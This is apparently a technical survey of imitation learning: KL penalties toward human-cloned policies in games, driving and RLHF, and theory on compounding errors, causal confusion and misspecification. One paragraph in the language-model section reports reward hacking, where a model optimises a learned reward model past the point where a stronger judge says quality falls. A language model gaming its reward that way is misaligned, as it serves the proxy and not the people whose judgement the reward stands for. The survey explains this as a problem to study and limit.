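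In chess, a policy cloned from players rated 1900 to 1999 predicted 53.2% of such players' moves. Search with a moderate penalty raised this to 54.3%, while search with a weaker penalty lowered it to 52.4%. In Go, the cloned policy predicted 57.8% of moves, compared with 58.5% for search with a moderate penalty and 57.1% with a weaker one. In both games, search with the moderate penalty also won more than 85% of its games against the cloned policy. This search made the programs stronger and slightly more human-like, which fits the researchers' suggestion that strong players plan ahead too.

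Diplomacy, a seven-player board game of alliances and betrayals, is a better test of the penalty itself. Jacob and colleagues compared searches with and without it in a version of the game that forbids conversation. All the searches used the same cloned policy to propose moves and the same estimates of each position's value, both derived from human games, so none had more human data than another. With a penalty weight of 0.001, the penalised search scored about 5% higher than ordinary search and predicted human moves about 6% better. With a weight of 0.1, it predicted human moves as well as the cloned policy did and scored 1.4 times as much.

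Initialising a Diplomacy agent from human play did not keep it human-like during self-play. Jacob and colleagues also tested two earlier agents trained by self-play. The one trained from scratch predicted only 29.1% of human moves, and the one that started from a human-cloned policy predicted only 37.8%. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game, search with the imitation penalty played much better than the cloned policy and predicted human moves at least as well.

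The opponents in the chess, Go and Diplomacy matches were programs, and the only human involvement was through recorded moves. In later work on Diplomacy, Bakhtin and colleagues used the penalty in training as well as in search. According to Cornelisse and colleagues, this line of research produced agents that coordinate better with human partners.

Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, applied the penalty to simulated driving. They cloned a reference policy from 30 minutes of human driving, then trained a new policy by self-play with a small penalty for departing from the reference. In their test, the new policy controlled one car while all the others replayed recorded human drives. Over 10,000 unseen scenes, it collided 14.65% of the time, compared with 27.30% for self-play without the penalty. It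 also reached its destination more often (76.30% compared with 67.40%), but left the road slightly more often (9.25% compared with 7.00%). The cloned policy had a similar collision rate, 14.40%, but reached its destination only 43.95% of the time.

Training a policy in recorded human traffic can also help. When Cornelisse and Vinitsky trained a policy without the penalty among recorded cars instead of copies of itself, its collision rate in the same test fell from 27.30% to 19.50%. Adding the penalty lowered the rate to 11.35%. The penalty and the recorded traffic each reduced collisions, with or without the other.

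*SPACER* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) used a much larger reference policy, trained on a large public dataset of recorded traffic from Waymo. The reference policy receives the state of the whole scene, while each learner receives information only about its own surroundings. On a measure of how closely simulated traffic resembles the recordings, with a maximum of 1, SPACER's policies scored 0.741, compared with 0.716 for Cornelisse and Vinitsky's method and 0.710 for plain PPO.

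Chang and colleagues had also added a reward for actions that are probable under the reference policy, so they tested the parts separately. The task reward alone gave 0.70, adding the reward for probable actions gave 0.69, and adding the KL penalty instead gave 0.73. Cornelisse and colleagues object that pedestrians and cyclists repeated recorded movements during training, which mixes the penalty's effect with that of the recordings. In another of Chang and colleagues' experiments, the policy controlled the pedestrians and cyclists too, and removing the KL penalty cut their realism from 0.729 to 0.607, which largely answers the objection.

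Even a reference policy that scored only 0.636 produced a learner that scored 0.732. The score is flawed, however, because it rewards repeating what the recorded driver did. Chang and colleagues give the example of a car that loses points for legally driving straight on where the recorded car had turned into a parking lot.

To find out how little human driving data is enough, Cornelisse and colleagues varied the amount used to train the reference policy. They trained each self-play policy for 20 billion steps, equal to about 63 years of driving, with a reward of +1 for reaching the destination and −1 for a collision or for leaving the road. They then tested each one in 10,000 unseen scenes.

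The human drivers in this test are again recordings, and their cars can hit the policy's car from behind. The researchers therefore separately counted at-fault collisions, in which the policy's car was moving toward a vehicle in front of it. The clean-drive rate in the table is the share of drives that reached the destination without a collision or leaving the road.

| Human driving data | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Left the road | Clean drives |
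|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% | 97.6% |

Thirty minutes of data barely changed the clean-drive rate, because the car collided less but left the road more often. The collisions also became milder, as the share of collisions with a speed change above 15 miles per hour at impact fell from 23.3% to 2.0%.

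With only ten minutes of data, at-fault collisions fell, but total collisions rose and fewer drives were clean. But in the 200 scenes where the most paths crossed, ten minutes of data reduced both at-fault collisions, from 4.9% to 3.0%, and total collisions, from 8.7% to 6.9%.

No policy in this comparison had a warm start, so the improvement must come from the penalty and the data behind it. Imitation alone would not have been enough, since the reference policy cloned from 30 minutes of driving completed only 37.1% of its drives cleanly. All the policies, including the one without a penalty, trained on road maps, starting positions and destinations from as many as 50,000 recorded scenes. These scenes mattered a great deal, since the at-fault collision rate was 14% with the same 30 minutes of driving data but only ten scenes to practise in.

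Much of the penalty's effect may come from slower driving. Because later rewards count for less, a policy without the penalty drives faster. Drives lasted 38 steps on average without the penalty and 64 with it. A reward that discouraged fast driving might have prevented some of the same collisions, but Cornelisse and colleagues deliberately kept such terms out of the reward.

The policies were also tested among simple rule-based cars that react, unlike the recorded traffic, again in the 200 scenes with the most crossing paths. With 30 minutes of data, the penalty reduced at-fault collisions from 3.8% to 2.8%, but the clean-drive rate stayed at about 89%. The benefit was smaller than in recorded traffic, and neither test involved a live human driver.

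A penalty can also make a policy resemble one particular person. In *Towards an Autonomous Test Driver*, Subosits, Lee and colleagues (2024) set out to build a simulated racing driver that engineers could use to adjust a car for a given professional. Their reinforcement-learning agent beat the professional's best lap by 1.75 seconds in the standard car, but it braked later and kept closer to the inside of the bends. Adding an imitation loss brought its choices much closer to his, and its lap times still matched or beat his. The researchers added his recorded laps to the training data at the same time, so the loss may not account for all of the resemblance.

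### Language models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback begins with people choosing between pairs of responses. A reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then trains to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes a KL penalty as typical at this stage, often with the model from supervised fine-tuning as the reference policy. The penalty is an indirect form of imitation, since the reference policy learned from demonstrated responses.

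The program usually applies the penalty token by token. Each token's penalty is a weight times ln(π/π_ref), where π and π_ref are the probabilities that the learner and the reference policy assign to the token. If the learner assigns a probability of 0.5 and the reference policy assigns 0.1, the logarithm is 1.61, so with a weight of 0.1 the penalty is 0.16. The penalty is negative when the learner assigns the token a lower probability than the reference policy does. The program adds the reward model's score only at the end of the response.

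The penalty is mainly meant to limit reward hacking, since the reward model only approximates people's judgement. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which Gao and colleagues scored responses with both the reward model used in training and a stronger one that was not. As the language model moved away from its starting point, the score from the training reward model kept rising, while the score from the stronger one rose and then fell.

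That is a good argument for restraint, but it doesn't show that limiting distance from the supervised model is the best form of restraint. Wang and colleagues point out that this limit also blocks real improvements. Instead of using an explicit KL penalty, their method adjusts the reward so that the model is never far behind the best policy under any reward close to the learned one. At its peak, the method scored 1.43 on the held-out reward model, compared with 1.27 for GRPO and 1.20 for PPO.

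The case for a penalty is weaker when a program can check the answer. *DAPO* (2025), the GRPO variant without a penalty toward a reference policy, gives a reward of +1 for a correct final answer and −1 for a wrong one, so there is no reward model to exploit. It also argues that a model learning to write long chains of reasoning has to move far from where it started, so limiting that movement is unnecessary. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) cites four other works that argued for removing the penalty on similar grounds.

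*APO* (2025) compares training a model that handles both images and text with and without an imitation penalty. The model trained without it learned faster and scored higher on a test of mathematical reasoning at most points in training, but did consistently worse on general benchmarks, which *APO* attributes to forgetting. Penalizing departures from the original model helps preserve abilities that a reward for correct reasoning does not cover.

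In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), training easily collapsed without the penalty, and a weight of just 0.0001 prevented this. According to the single-step formula for the best policy under a reverse KL penalty, so small a weight has little effect on responses that earn more reward than others. But among responses that earn the same reward, the best policy still favours those that are more probable under the reference policy. Such ties are very common when the reward is simply right or wrong. This might explain why a tiny penalty has such a different effect from none, although the pull would be weak and the researchers suspect something particular to their spatial problems.

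*Scaling Up RL* recommends keeping the penalty because it steadies training, preserves variety in the model's responses and makes the model less likely to learn from misleading rewards. In long runs, however, the penalty grew until it dominated the objective and progress slowed. The remedy was to periodically replace the reference policy with a recent copy of the learner. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also refreshes the reference policy this way when training models to give shorter answers. Without some constraint, such a model can learn to stop early and lose its ability to reason. Like Zhang and Ba's running average, a refreshed reference policy prevents sudden changes but does not keep the model close to the demonstrations for long.

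Current practice therefore depends on the type of reward. When a reward model approximates human judgement, a KL penalty toward the supervised model was still the textbook approach in August 2026. When a program can check the answers, there is no standard approach. Some developers drop the penalty, some keep it at a very small weight, and others update the reference policy as the learner changes.

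## Why small imitation errors compound

When a human driver stays in the middle of the road, recordings of their driving contain no examples from near the edge. A learner that copies those recordings will eventually drift toward the edge because its steering is never a perfect copy. It has no example to follow there, so it is likely to drift further.

This problem came up in one of the earliest projects to steer a vehicle with a neural network. ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle in a Neural Network) was a small network at Carnegie Mellon University that turned sensor images into steering commands for a modified Chevy van. Its first version learned from 1,200 computer-generated pictures of roads, seen from many positions and angles. Each was labelled with the steering that would bring the van to the centre of the road 7 metres ahead. Pomerleau hoped to train the network on a person's driving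 instead, but warned in *ALVINN* (1988) that the network would need examples of returning to the centre after a mistake as well as examples of accurate driving.

Pomerleau's *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1990) describes a way to create training examples of recovering from steering errors without having the driver make those errors. The program shifted and rotated each camera image to make 14 more, in which the van appeared up to 1.25 metres to one side and turned by up to 6 degrees. For each new image, it adjusted the driver's steering so that the van would still head for the point the driver had been aiming at. After about five minutes of human driving at 4 miles per hour, the network could drive at up to 20 miles per hour, even on stretches of road that were not in its training data. Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks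 for Autonomous Navigation* (1991) describes another version that used only sideways shifts, seven in each direction in steps of 0.25 metres.

The method depends on the simple geometry of steering. If the road is roughly flat and the camera's position is known, a program can calculate what the camera would record if the van were one metre further left, and how the van should steer from there. No such calculation exists for a robot hand that is losing its grip on a cup.

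### A bound that grows with the square of the horizon

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a limit on how much damage imitation errors can do. Their theorem counts costs instead of rewards. Each step costs between 0 and 1, and C(π) is the expected total cost when the policy π acts for T steps. If π_E is the expert's policy and the learner has an error rate of ε on the expert's states, then

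C(π) ≤ C(π_E) + T²ε.

Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) explain the square in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* by considering when the learner first makes a mistake. If the expert always takes the same action in a given state, a full proof along these lines takes four steps.

1. Let the expert drive the whole episode. At every step, note what the learner would have done without carrying it out, and mark the step if the two actions differ. Call the probability of a mark at step t ε_t. The error rate ε is the average of ε_1 to ε_T, so these probabilities add up to Tε.
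2. Now let the learner drive, with the same gusts of wind and the same random choices as before. Until the first marked step it does exactly what the expert did, so it passes through the same states at the same cost. Its first mistake therefore falls on step t with a probability of at most ε_t.
3. After a first mistake at step t, there are T − t + 1 steps left to pay for, including step t itself. The learner can pay at most 1 more than the expert on each, which makes at most T in all.
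4. The expected extra cost is the sum, over all steps, of the probability that the first mistake comes then times the most it can cost. This is at most T(ε_1 + … + ε_T) = T · Tε = T²ε.

One factor of T comes from the number of steps at which a mistake can happen, and the other comes from the number of steps its consequences can last. If the error rate is the same at every step, the more exact sum in steps 3 and 4 is εT(T + 1)/2, or about half of T²ε.

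The bound scales with the range of possible costs per step, so it would be ten times as high if a step off the road could cost 10 instead of 1. With a maximum of 1 per step, an episode of T steps can't cost more than T, so the bound is uninformative once T²ε exceeds T. For ε = 0.01, this happens beyond 100 steps.

The theorem is easy to apply because ε is measured on the expert's states. An engineer can estimate ε from recordings held out of training, before the learner drives the car. The cloning loss can also be used in place of ε, because −ln π(a | s) is at least 1 − π(a | s), the probability that the learner picks a different action.

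The bound holds whatever the learner does after its first mistake, because the proof assigns the maximum loss to every remaining step, even if the car would have rolled back to the centre by itself. The bound is therefore a worst case, and the next section covers later results in which cloning does much better.

Some tasks reach the worst case. Ross and colleagues cite an example from the 2010 work with a cost of exactly (1 − εT) · C(π_E) + T²ε. A fork at the start of a road gives the same cost. Suppose the learner takes the wrong branch with probability Tε and agrees with the driver everywhere else, so its error rate averaged over the drive is ε. If every step on the wrong branch costs 1, the learner's total cost is T with probability Tε and otherwise equals the driver's. For T = 10 and ε = 0.01, the learner takes the wrong branch one time in ten. If the driver's own cost is zero, the expected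 extra cost is 1, the most the bound allows.

Ross and colleagues also cite a case from sequence prediction, due to Kääriäinen, which is closer to text generation. A program learns to predict each item in a sequence from the correct previous item, with an error rate of ε. When it has to build on its own predictions instead, the expected number of mistakes in T items can be as high as

T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1))/(4ε) + 1/2.

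With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, this comes to about 29 mistakes, where the error rate alone would suggest one.

Rajaraman and colleagues object that cloning would solve Ross and Bagnell's example perfectly after a single demonstration. The example proves that an error rate of ε can greatly worsen performance, but not that a cloned policy would have that error rate. They constructed harder tasks in which some states are missing from the demonstrations, so the learner has no information about what the expert would do there. For any learner given N demonstrations, there is such a task with S states on which the learner falls short of the expert by an amount at least proportional to S·T²/N. The quadratic growth therefore does occur in some tasks and is not just the result of a loose bound.

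### How much one mistake costs

On the narrow road, suppose that the human driver never leaves the road, that each step off it costs 1, and that the learner errs with probability 0.01 at every step while it is on the road. In one version of the road there is a ditch on both sides, and a single mistake leaves the car off the road for good. The first mistake comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), so the expected cost is

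Σ ε(1 − ε)^(t−1) · (T − t + 1), summed over t = 1 to T.

In the other version, the verge is flat and the car returns to the road after one step. Each mistake then adds a cost of 1, so the expected total cost is Tε.

| Steps (T) | Ditch: off the road for good | Flat verge: back after one step | Bound (T²ε) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 100 | 37 | 1 | 100 |
| 600 | 501 | 6 | 3,600 |

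Lengthening the drive from 10 steps to 100 multiplies the cost by 10 beside the flat verge and by about 70 beside the ditch. In the one-minute drive of 600 steps, the car beside the ditch spends most of its time in the ditch. To keep the expected cost of that drive at 1, a learner beside the flat verge can make one mistake every 600 steps, or one a minute. Beside the ditch, it can make only about one every 180,000 steps, or one every five hours of driving.

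The two roads differ in their recoverability, u, which is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert acts from then on. Write Q_E(s, a) for the expected cost of taking action a in state s and then letting the expert drive to the end. Then u is the largest value of

Q_E(s, a) − Q_E(s, a_E)

over all actions and all the states and times the learner can reach, where a_E is the expert's action. Despite the name, a low u means that mistakes are easy to recover from. On the flat road u is 1. Beside the ditch it is T, because a mistake on the first step spoils the entire drive and even the expert cannot undo it. Many real tasks lie in between. If an expert needs two seconds to bring a car back from a soft verge, u is about 20 steps, however long the drive.

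Ross and colleagues show why each mistake adds at most u to the total cost. Suppose the learner controls the first part of an episode and the expert controls the rest. Moving the handover one step later changes the total cost only through the learner's action at that step, which adds nothing if it is correct and at most u if it is wrong. Moving the handover step by step from the start of the episode to the end replaces the expert with the learner throughout, so the learner's extra cost is at most u times the expected number of mistakes it makes while in control.

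The learner makes those mistakes in the states it reaches itself, where its error rate may be far above ε. Suppose the expert could leave the flat verge in one step, so that u is 1, but the learner has no recordings from the verge and stays there once it arrives. Over 100 steps it makes 37 mistakes that each add 1 to the total, so the total is the same as beside the ditch. A low u alone therefore doesn't protect a cloned policy, but it does mean the policy would do well if it were trained on what the expert does on the verge, which is the information DAgger collects. With a ditch, that information would come too late to help, and the only remedy is to avoid the first mistake.

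Bagnell (2015), in *An Invitation to Imitation*, similarly recommends reading T as how long one mistake can continue to have effects, which may be much shorter than the whole task. A car that passes through a straight, easy stretch every half minute may in effect start afresh each time.

### Why more demonstrations may not help

Demonstrations of skilled driving contain few recoveries because a skilled driver rarely needs to recover. If twenty drives never show the road from the verge, another twenty by the same driver probably won't either. The extra data make the learner more accurate in the middle of the road, which delays its first mistake, but the learner is no better at recovering from it.

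Ross and colleagues observed this in two video games. In Super Tux Kart, a person demonstrated how to steer a kart around a track that floats in space, and a linear controller learned to predict the steering from a 25-by-19-pixel image. Each lap provided about 1,000 recorded steps. Training on more laps did not reduce how often the kart fell off the track, because the laps were all very similar and did not show how to recover from the learner's errors. Bagnell puts the number of falls at three to four per lap. The game returned the kart to the centre of the track after each fall, so the kart could fall repeatedly without ending the drive.

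The other game was Super Mario Bros., with a planning program as the expert. The planner could read the game's internal state and simulate the consequences of its actions exactly, and it played almost perfectly. It always jumped over obstacles from some distance away, so its recordings never showed Mario pressed against one. The learner sometimes ended up in that position and often stayed stuck there. Its performance levelled off as the researchers added demonstrations. An expert that occasionally ran into obstacles might have better taught the learner how to get past them.

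An instructor could swerve deliberately to record some recoveries, but the learner will copy the swerves too unless the program stops recording during them. Swerving is also dangerous in traffic, and the instructor would have to guess which mistakes the learner will make.

More demonstrations do help when the learner's main problem is that it hasn't seen all the situations the expert regularly handles. Suppose a task has S states and T steps, and the learner gets N demonstrations from an expert who always acts the same way in the same state. Rajaraman and colleagues proved that the gap between cloning's performance and the expert's is then at most proportional to S·T²/N, which matches their worst case. Doubling the number of demonstrations halves this limit, while doubling the length of the task quadruples it. Their analysis treats every state separately and lets the policy copy the expert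 exactly in each state it has seen. But the kart's controller had to fit a single linear rule to every image, so its error rate probably leveled off well above zero.

### Telling compounding error from other failures

A cloned policy may drive off the road because of overfitting, in which a model fits its training examples closely but predicts poorly on new ones. Testing the policy on recordings kept out of training can detect overfitting, and Bagnell reports that the kart controller's error on such recordings was close to its training error. This test cannot detect compounding error, because the held-out recordings also come from the expert's drives and contain the same narrow range of states.

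Bagnell also rules out the possibility that the kart's linear controller was too simple for the task. The same kind of controller learned to complete laps without falling once DAgger gave it suitable data.

Compounding error is the amount by which the learner does worse than its expert, so a poor expert is a separate problem. In the theorem, C(π_E) includes the expert's own failings, which a perfect copy would share without adding any. Santana treats both problems as covariate shift, another name for distribution shift, because flawed demonstrations can also lead a learner into states the expert never meant to visit. Better demonstrations fix the faults of a poor expert, but they don't necessarily prevent compounding error. In Super Mario Bros., a learner trained on demonstrations from a near-perfect planner still got stuck.

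### Misleading cues

A learner can also fail because it relies on the wrong feature of its input, which researchers call causal confusion. In an early example, Pomerleau trained an ALVINN network on a dirt road that had hard-to-see edges but a distinct ditch on the right. The network drove well in that direction. On the way back it swerved from side to side, because it had learned to steer by the ditch, which was now on the left.

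De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, illustrate the problem with a car whose dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The light is on during almost all of the recorded braking, so a policy can predict the driver's braking very well from the light alone. When that policy drives, it waits for the light to come on before braking, but the light only comes on after it brakes. An identical network that cannot see the dashboard has to watch for pedestrians instead, and it drives better.

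A policy can have a low error rate on recorded drives and still fail when it drives by itself. Suppose a driver brakes six times in a 600-step drive, for 20 steps each time. A policy that always repeats the previous action is wrong on this recording only when braking starts or stops, which is 12 steps, or 2%. When the policy drives by itself, the previous action is its own, so if it starts with the brake off, it never brakes.

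De Haan and colleagues tested this by adding the expert's previous action to the input in several standard control tasks and Atari games. Policies without the extra input approached the expert's score as demonstrations increased, while those with it needed many more demonstrations to do equally well or failed completely. In Pong, the policy with the extra input predicted the expert's held-out actions better but still played worse. De Haan and colleagues found the same pattern in an earlier driving experiment in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A policy that also received the car's recent path predicted the recorded driving better than one that did not. But it drove little more than half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions, though the collision counts varied widely.

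Copying the previous action is a common form of the problem, according to *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020). Pomerleau guarded against something like it in 1988. ALVINN's first version received a signal for whether the road was lighter or darker than its surroundings in the previous image, and had to output the corresponding signal for the current image. Since the answer rarely changed, Pomerleau randomized the incoming signal early in training to stop the network from passing it on. The problem persists in recent robotics work such as *CIVIL* (2025), which describes a robot learning to pick up a coffee cup that always stands next to a bowl. The robot may learn to find the cup by looking for the bowl, which works only until someone moves one of them.

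Researchers disagree about whether causal confusion is distinct from distribution shift. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, argue that it is a form of distribution shift. In de Haan and colleagues' experiments, the learner could observe everything that influenced the expert, so cloning would have learned the right rule from unlimited data covering every combination of inputs. Spencer and colleagues think it failed because the data or the model was limited and the errors were concentrated in the few steps where the cue points to the wrong action. Once the learner brakes by mistake, it treats its own braking as a cue to keep braking. They accept that cloning could fail even with unlimited data if some of the causes of the expert's actions were hidden from the learner.

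Their account fits the brake light example, because the policy's own actions control the cue, but it fits the ditch example less well. The ditch changed sides because Pomerleau turned the van around, not because the network had made a mistake. A misleading cue can therefore cause failure before any error has compounded.

The distinction matters in practice because hiding an input can stop a learner from relying on a misleading cue, but it doesn't teach a car to get back onto the road from the verge. De Haan and colleagues trained one network to work with any subset of its inputs. They then looked for the right subset, either by driving with different subsets and comparing the rewards or by asking the expert about states in which the subsets led to different actions. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* targets only the previous action, which lets the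 learner train on recordings alone, without driving.

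## When errors compound and when they do not

Under Ross and Bagnell's bound, the performance gap between a cloned policy and the expert can grow with the square of the horizon, and in some tasks it does. Researchers have since argued about whether quadratic growth is inherent to imitation or only a result of one way of analysing it. The answer depends mainly on which policies the learner can represent and on whether its actions are discrete or continuous.

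### A worst case for every algorithm

Rajaraman and colleagues proved that on some tasks the learner's loss is at least proportional to S·T²/N. This lower bound also holds for a learner that acts in the task for N episodes and asks the expert what to do in each state it reaches. DAgger learns this way, so in the worst case it cannot beat cloning.

The task behind the proof resembles the road with a ditch. One of its S states is a dead end that earns nothing. In every other state, the expert's action leads to a new state drawn at random, and any other action leads to the dead end for the rest of the episode. One state comes up most of the time, while each of the remaining S − 2 has a probability of 1/(N + 1) per step. After N demonstrations, a given rare state has about a 37% chance of never having come up at a given step, in which case the learner has to guess the expert's action.

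Asking the expert questions doesn't help, because the learner can keep asking useful questions only while it does what the expert says. Any other action leads to the dead end, where there is nothing left to learn. The learner gets the most information by following the expert to the end of the episode, which produces an ordinary demonstration.

The result also depends on letting the expert act differently in the same state at different steps, so that what the expert does in a state at step 12 is no evidence of what it would do there at step 13. With ten rare states, two possible actions, 100 steps worth one point each, and 1,000 demonstrations, the learner guesses wrong on about 0.18% of steps and loses about 9 of the 100 points. If the expert always did the same thing in the same state, each demonstration would give the learner 100 chances to see that state instead of one. The rare states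 would have to be 100 times rarer for the learner to miss them as often, and it would then lose only about 0.09 points. Under that restriction, the worst-case loss grows with T instead of T².

A learner can also do better when the effect of each action on the state is known, for example from an accurate simulator. Rajaraman and colleagues' method for this case splits the demonstrations in half and copies the expert in every state the first half covers. Elsewhere, it chooses actions so that the learner's paths through unfamiliar states match those in the second half as closely as possible. The loss is then at most proportional to S·T^1.5/N.

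### Linear growth when the learner can represent the expert

Foster and colleagues obtained a slower rate for ordinary cloning. Their result concerns the policy class, Π, which is the set of policies that training could produce, such as all the settings of a network's weights. Suppose that this class contains the expert's own policy, that the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, and that one set of parameters serves every step. If cloning uses the logarithmic loss, then with probability 1 − δ

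J(π_E) − J(π) ≤ 8R · ln(2|Π|/δ) / N,

where J is the expected total reward, R is the most an episode can earn and |Π| is the number of policies in the class. If every step can earn up to 1 point, R equals T and the limit grows linearly. If the only reward is 1 point for reaching the end of the road, the limit doesn't depend on T at all. With a million candidate policies and 1,000 demonstrations, the learner has a 95% probability of losing no more than 14% of R, whether the drive has 10 steps or 600. Similar limits hold for infinite classes, with a measure of the class's complexity in place of ln|Π|.

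The proof uses the probability p that the learner and the expert disagree at least once in an episode, rather than the number of wrong steps.

1. Because the learner and the expert pass through the same states until they first disagree, p is the same whichever of them is driving, and distribution shift drops out of the calculation.
2. An episode without a disagreement earns exactly what the expert would have earned. An episode with one loses at most R, so the expected loss is at most R·p.
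3. The logarithmic losses in an episode add up to the negative logarithm of the probability of all the expert's actions together. Cloning therefore selects the policy that makes the recorded episodes, taken whole, most probable.
4. Standard results on this kind of estimation limit the squared Hellinger distance between the learner's episodes and the expert's. This distance is Σ(√P − √Q)², where P and Q are the probabilities of an episode under the two policies and the sum runs over all episodes. It is 0 if the policies produce the same episodes equally often and 2 if they have none in common. The probability p is at most four times this distance.

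This is consistent with Ross and Bagnell's bound, which follows from step 2 when R equals T, since p is at most Tε. Their older analysis becomes too pessimistic when ε is estimated from a limited number of demonstrations. If the learner's mistakes are spread thinly over many episodes, longer demonstrations reveal more of them, so ε falls as T rises. If the mistakes cluster in a few episodes, p is much smaller than Tε.

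The assumption that steps share parameters explains the conflict with Rajaraman and colleagues' result. If each step has its own million candidate policies, ln|Π| is proportional to T, and the limit becomes quadratic in T again. Foster and colleagues point out that imitation learning in practice almost always shares parameters across steps, so the quadratic case is unusual.

Human experts rarely act the same way every time. When the expert's choices are partly random and each step can earn 1 point, the limit becomes proportional to T·√(ln|Π|/N), apart from smaller terms. It is still linear in T, but it shrinks slowly as demonstrations are added. Keeping the total loss below a fixed level requires a number of demonstrations proportional to T², rather than the T required for a deterministic expert. No algorithm can avoid the T² requirement in general, but a number proportional to T is enough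 if no single action changes the expected outcome by more than a fixed amount.

Querying the expert does not improve these rates in general either. Foster and colleagues built a task with two states, two actions and two candidate policies in which every learner's loss is at least proportional to T/N, even though mistakes are easy to recover from. But they also found tasks where queries help for a different reason. In one two-step task, the expert's first action follows a complicated random pattern, while the right response to a poor first action is simple. A learner with only recordings of the expert has to learn the pattern, whereas DAgger can ignore it and learn the response in a few episodes.

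Foster and colleagues used neural networks as experts and gave each learner the same architecture with fresh weights, so the learner could represent the expert's policy exactly. One expert controlled Walker2d, a simulated two-legged figure rewarded for moving forward, and another played the Atari game Beamrider. Episodes ranged from 50 to 500 steps, and they rescaled the rewards so that the expert's average total did not grow with length. As episodes got longer, the gap between learner and expert stayed about the same in Walker2d and shrank slightly in Beamrider, perhaps because longer episodes contain more examples.

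The gap did grow in a task where a small language model had to close a series of brackets in the right order. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the expert's weights, which became more complex on longer sequences, so copying the expert required a larger policy class. A simple driving game showed the same pattern, but more mildly. Their explanation fits the theory but relies on a rough measure of complexity. None of the experiments tested a policy class that did not contain the expert.

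### When no available policy matches the expert

In practice, the policy class often does not contain the expert's policy, a condition researchers call misspecification. The linear controller in Super Tux Kart could not reproduce a person's steering exactly, and a small language model cannot fully reproduce the text of a larger one. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) calls the resulting error irreducible because it depends only on the expert and the policy class, so neither a better algorithm nor more computation can remove it. The algorithm can still affect how far the learner's error exceeds that minimum.

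Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) proved in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that cloning can return a policy much further from the expert than the best policy in the class. If the best policy has a squared Hellinger distance of D from the expert, cloning with the logarithmic loss over T steps may return a policy whose squared distance is proportional to D·T, up to a fixed ceiling. This can happen even with unlimited demonstrations and perfect optimisation.

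An invented example shows how cloning can reject a good policy. Suppose the class contains only two policies for a 600-step drive. Policy A copies the driver perfectly except in snow, which falls on 1 drive in 1,000. On those drives, it gives the driver's action a probability of 0.00001 at each step. Policy B gives the driver's action a probability of 0.99 everywhere. The average loss per drive is 6.9 for A and 6.0 for B, so cloning selects B. But B makes at least one mistake on 99.8% of drives. On the road with a ditch, B spends an average of 501 steps off the road, whereas A spends at most 0.6. Cloning still selects B because the logarithmic loss on A's few snowy drives is large enough to outweigh A's perfect record on all the others.

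Such extreme probabilities can make the damage arbitrarily large, but Rohatgi and colleagues found that it still grows with T when every policy in the class avoids them. The same barrier applies to any objective that sums a separate loss for each step, including the objectives of interactive methods such as DAgger. An estimator that compares whole episodes avoids the growth in principle, so the demonstrations contain enough information, but the estimator is hard to compute. Rohatgi and colleagues proved, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that no efficient algorithm can stop the factor from growing with T for a simplified class of language models. An efficient algorithm can still divide the factor by any chosen constant, at least when there are two possible tokens.

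How quickly the loss grows also depends on how one measures the mismatch. Foster and colleagues note that if the best policy in the class has an error rate of ε per step, the loss can be proportional to R·T·ε, which is quadratic in T when R equals T. A strict enough measure of the difference between whole episodes removes the extra factor of T. *Learning When to Stop* (2026), which studies learners that can decline to act, likewise uses the probability that the best policy ever departs from the expert during an episode. That probability can be large even when the error rate is tiny. For example, a policy that differs from the driver on a random 1 step in 1,000 will differ at least once on 45% of 600-step drives. Measuring whole episodes therefore gives a useful guarantee only if the mismatch is extremely small or confined to a few episodes.

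### Continuous actions

The results so far treat each action as either right or wrong, which makes little sense for a steering angle. If the driver steers 2.30 degrees and the learner steers 2.31, that counts as an error. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, show that a learner can get closer to a smooth expert as examples accumulate and still have an error rate of 1. Both T²ε and Foster and colleagues' limit are uninformative in that case. The forces on Walker2d's joints are also continuous, so the flat results there are evidence about that task and don't follow from the theorem.

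Simchowitz and colleagues instead measured the distance between the learner's actions and the expert's. They studied stable systems, in which the effect of a nudge fades exponentially with or without the expert in control. Even in these systems, they constructed tasks in which the error on the expert's states is small but the reward lost when the learner acts is larger by a factor proportional to 1.05^T, up to a ceiling, where T is the number of steps. The value of 1.05^T is about 130 for 100 steps and more than 17,000 for 200. The result covers every algorithm that learns only from demonstrations, even one given the reward function, provided the learned policy responds smoothly to the state, has no memory and uses the same random noise, if any, in every state.

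The proof relies on two systems that produce identical demonstrations but need opposite corrections. In one version of their example, the state has two coordinates, x and y, and the action has two components, v and w. The systems are

System 1: next x = 1.5x + 0.75y + v, next y = −0.75x + w

System 2: next x = −0.875x + 0.75y + v, next y = w

Without control input, both systems return to zero. The expert for system 1 chooses v = −1.5x − 0.75y and w = 0.75x. The expert for system 2 chooses v = 0.875x − 0.75y and w = 0. Every demonstration starts with x = 0, where both experts choose v = −0.75y and w = 0, so x stays at zero and the recordings look the same.

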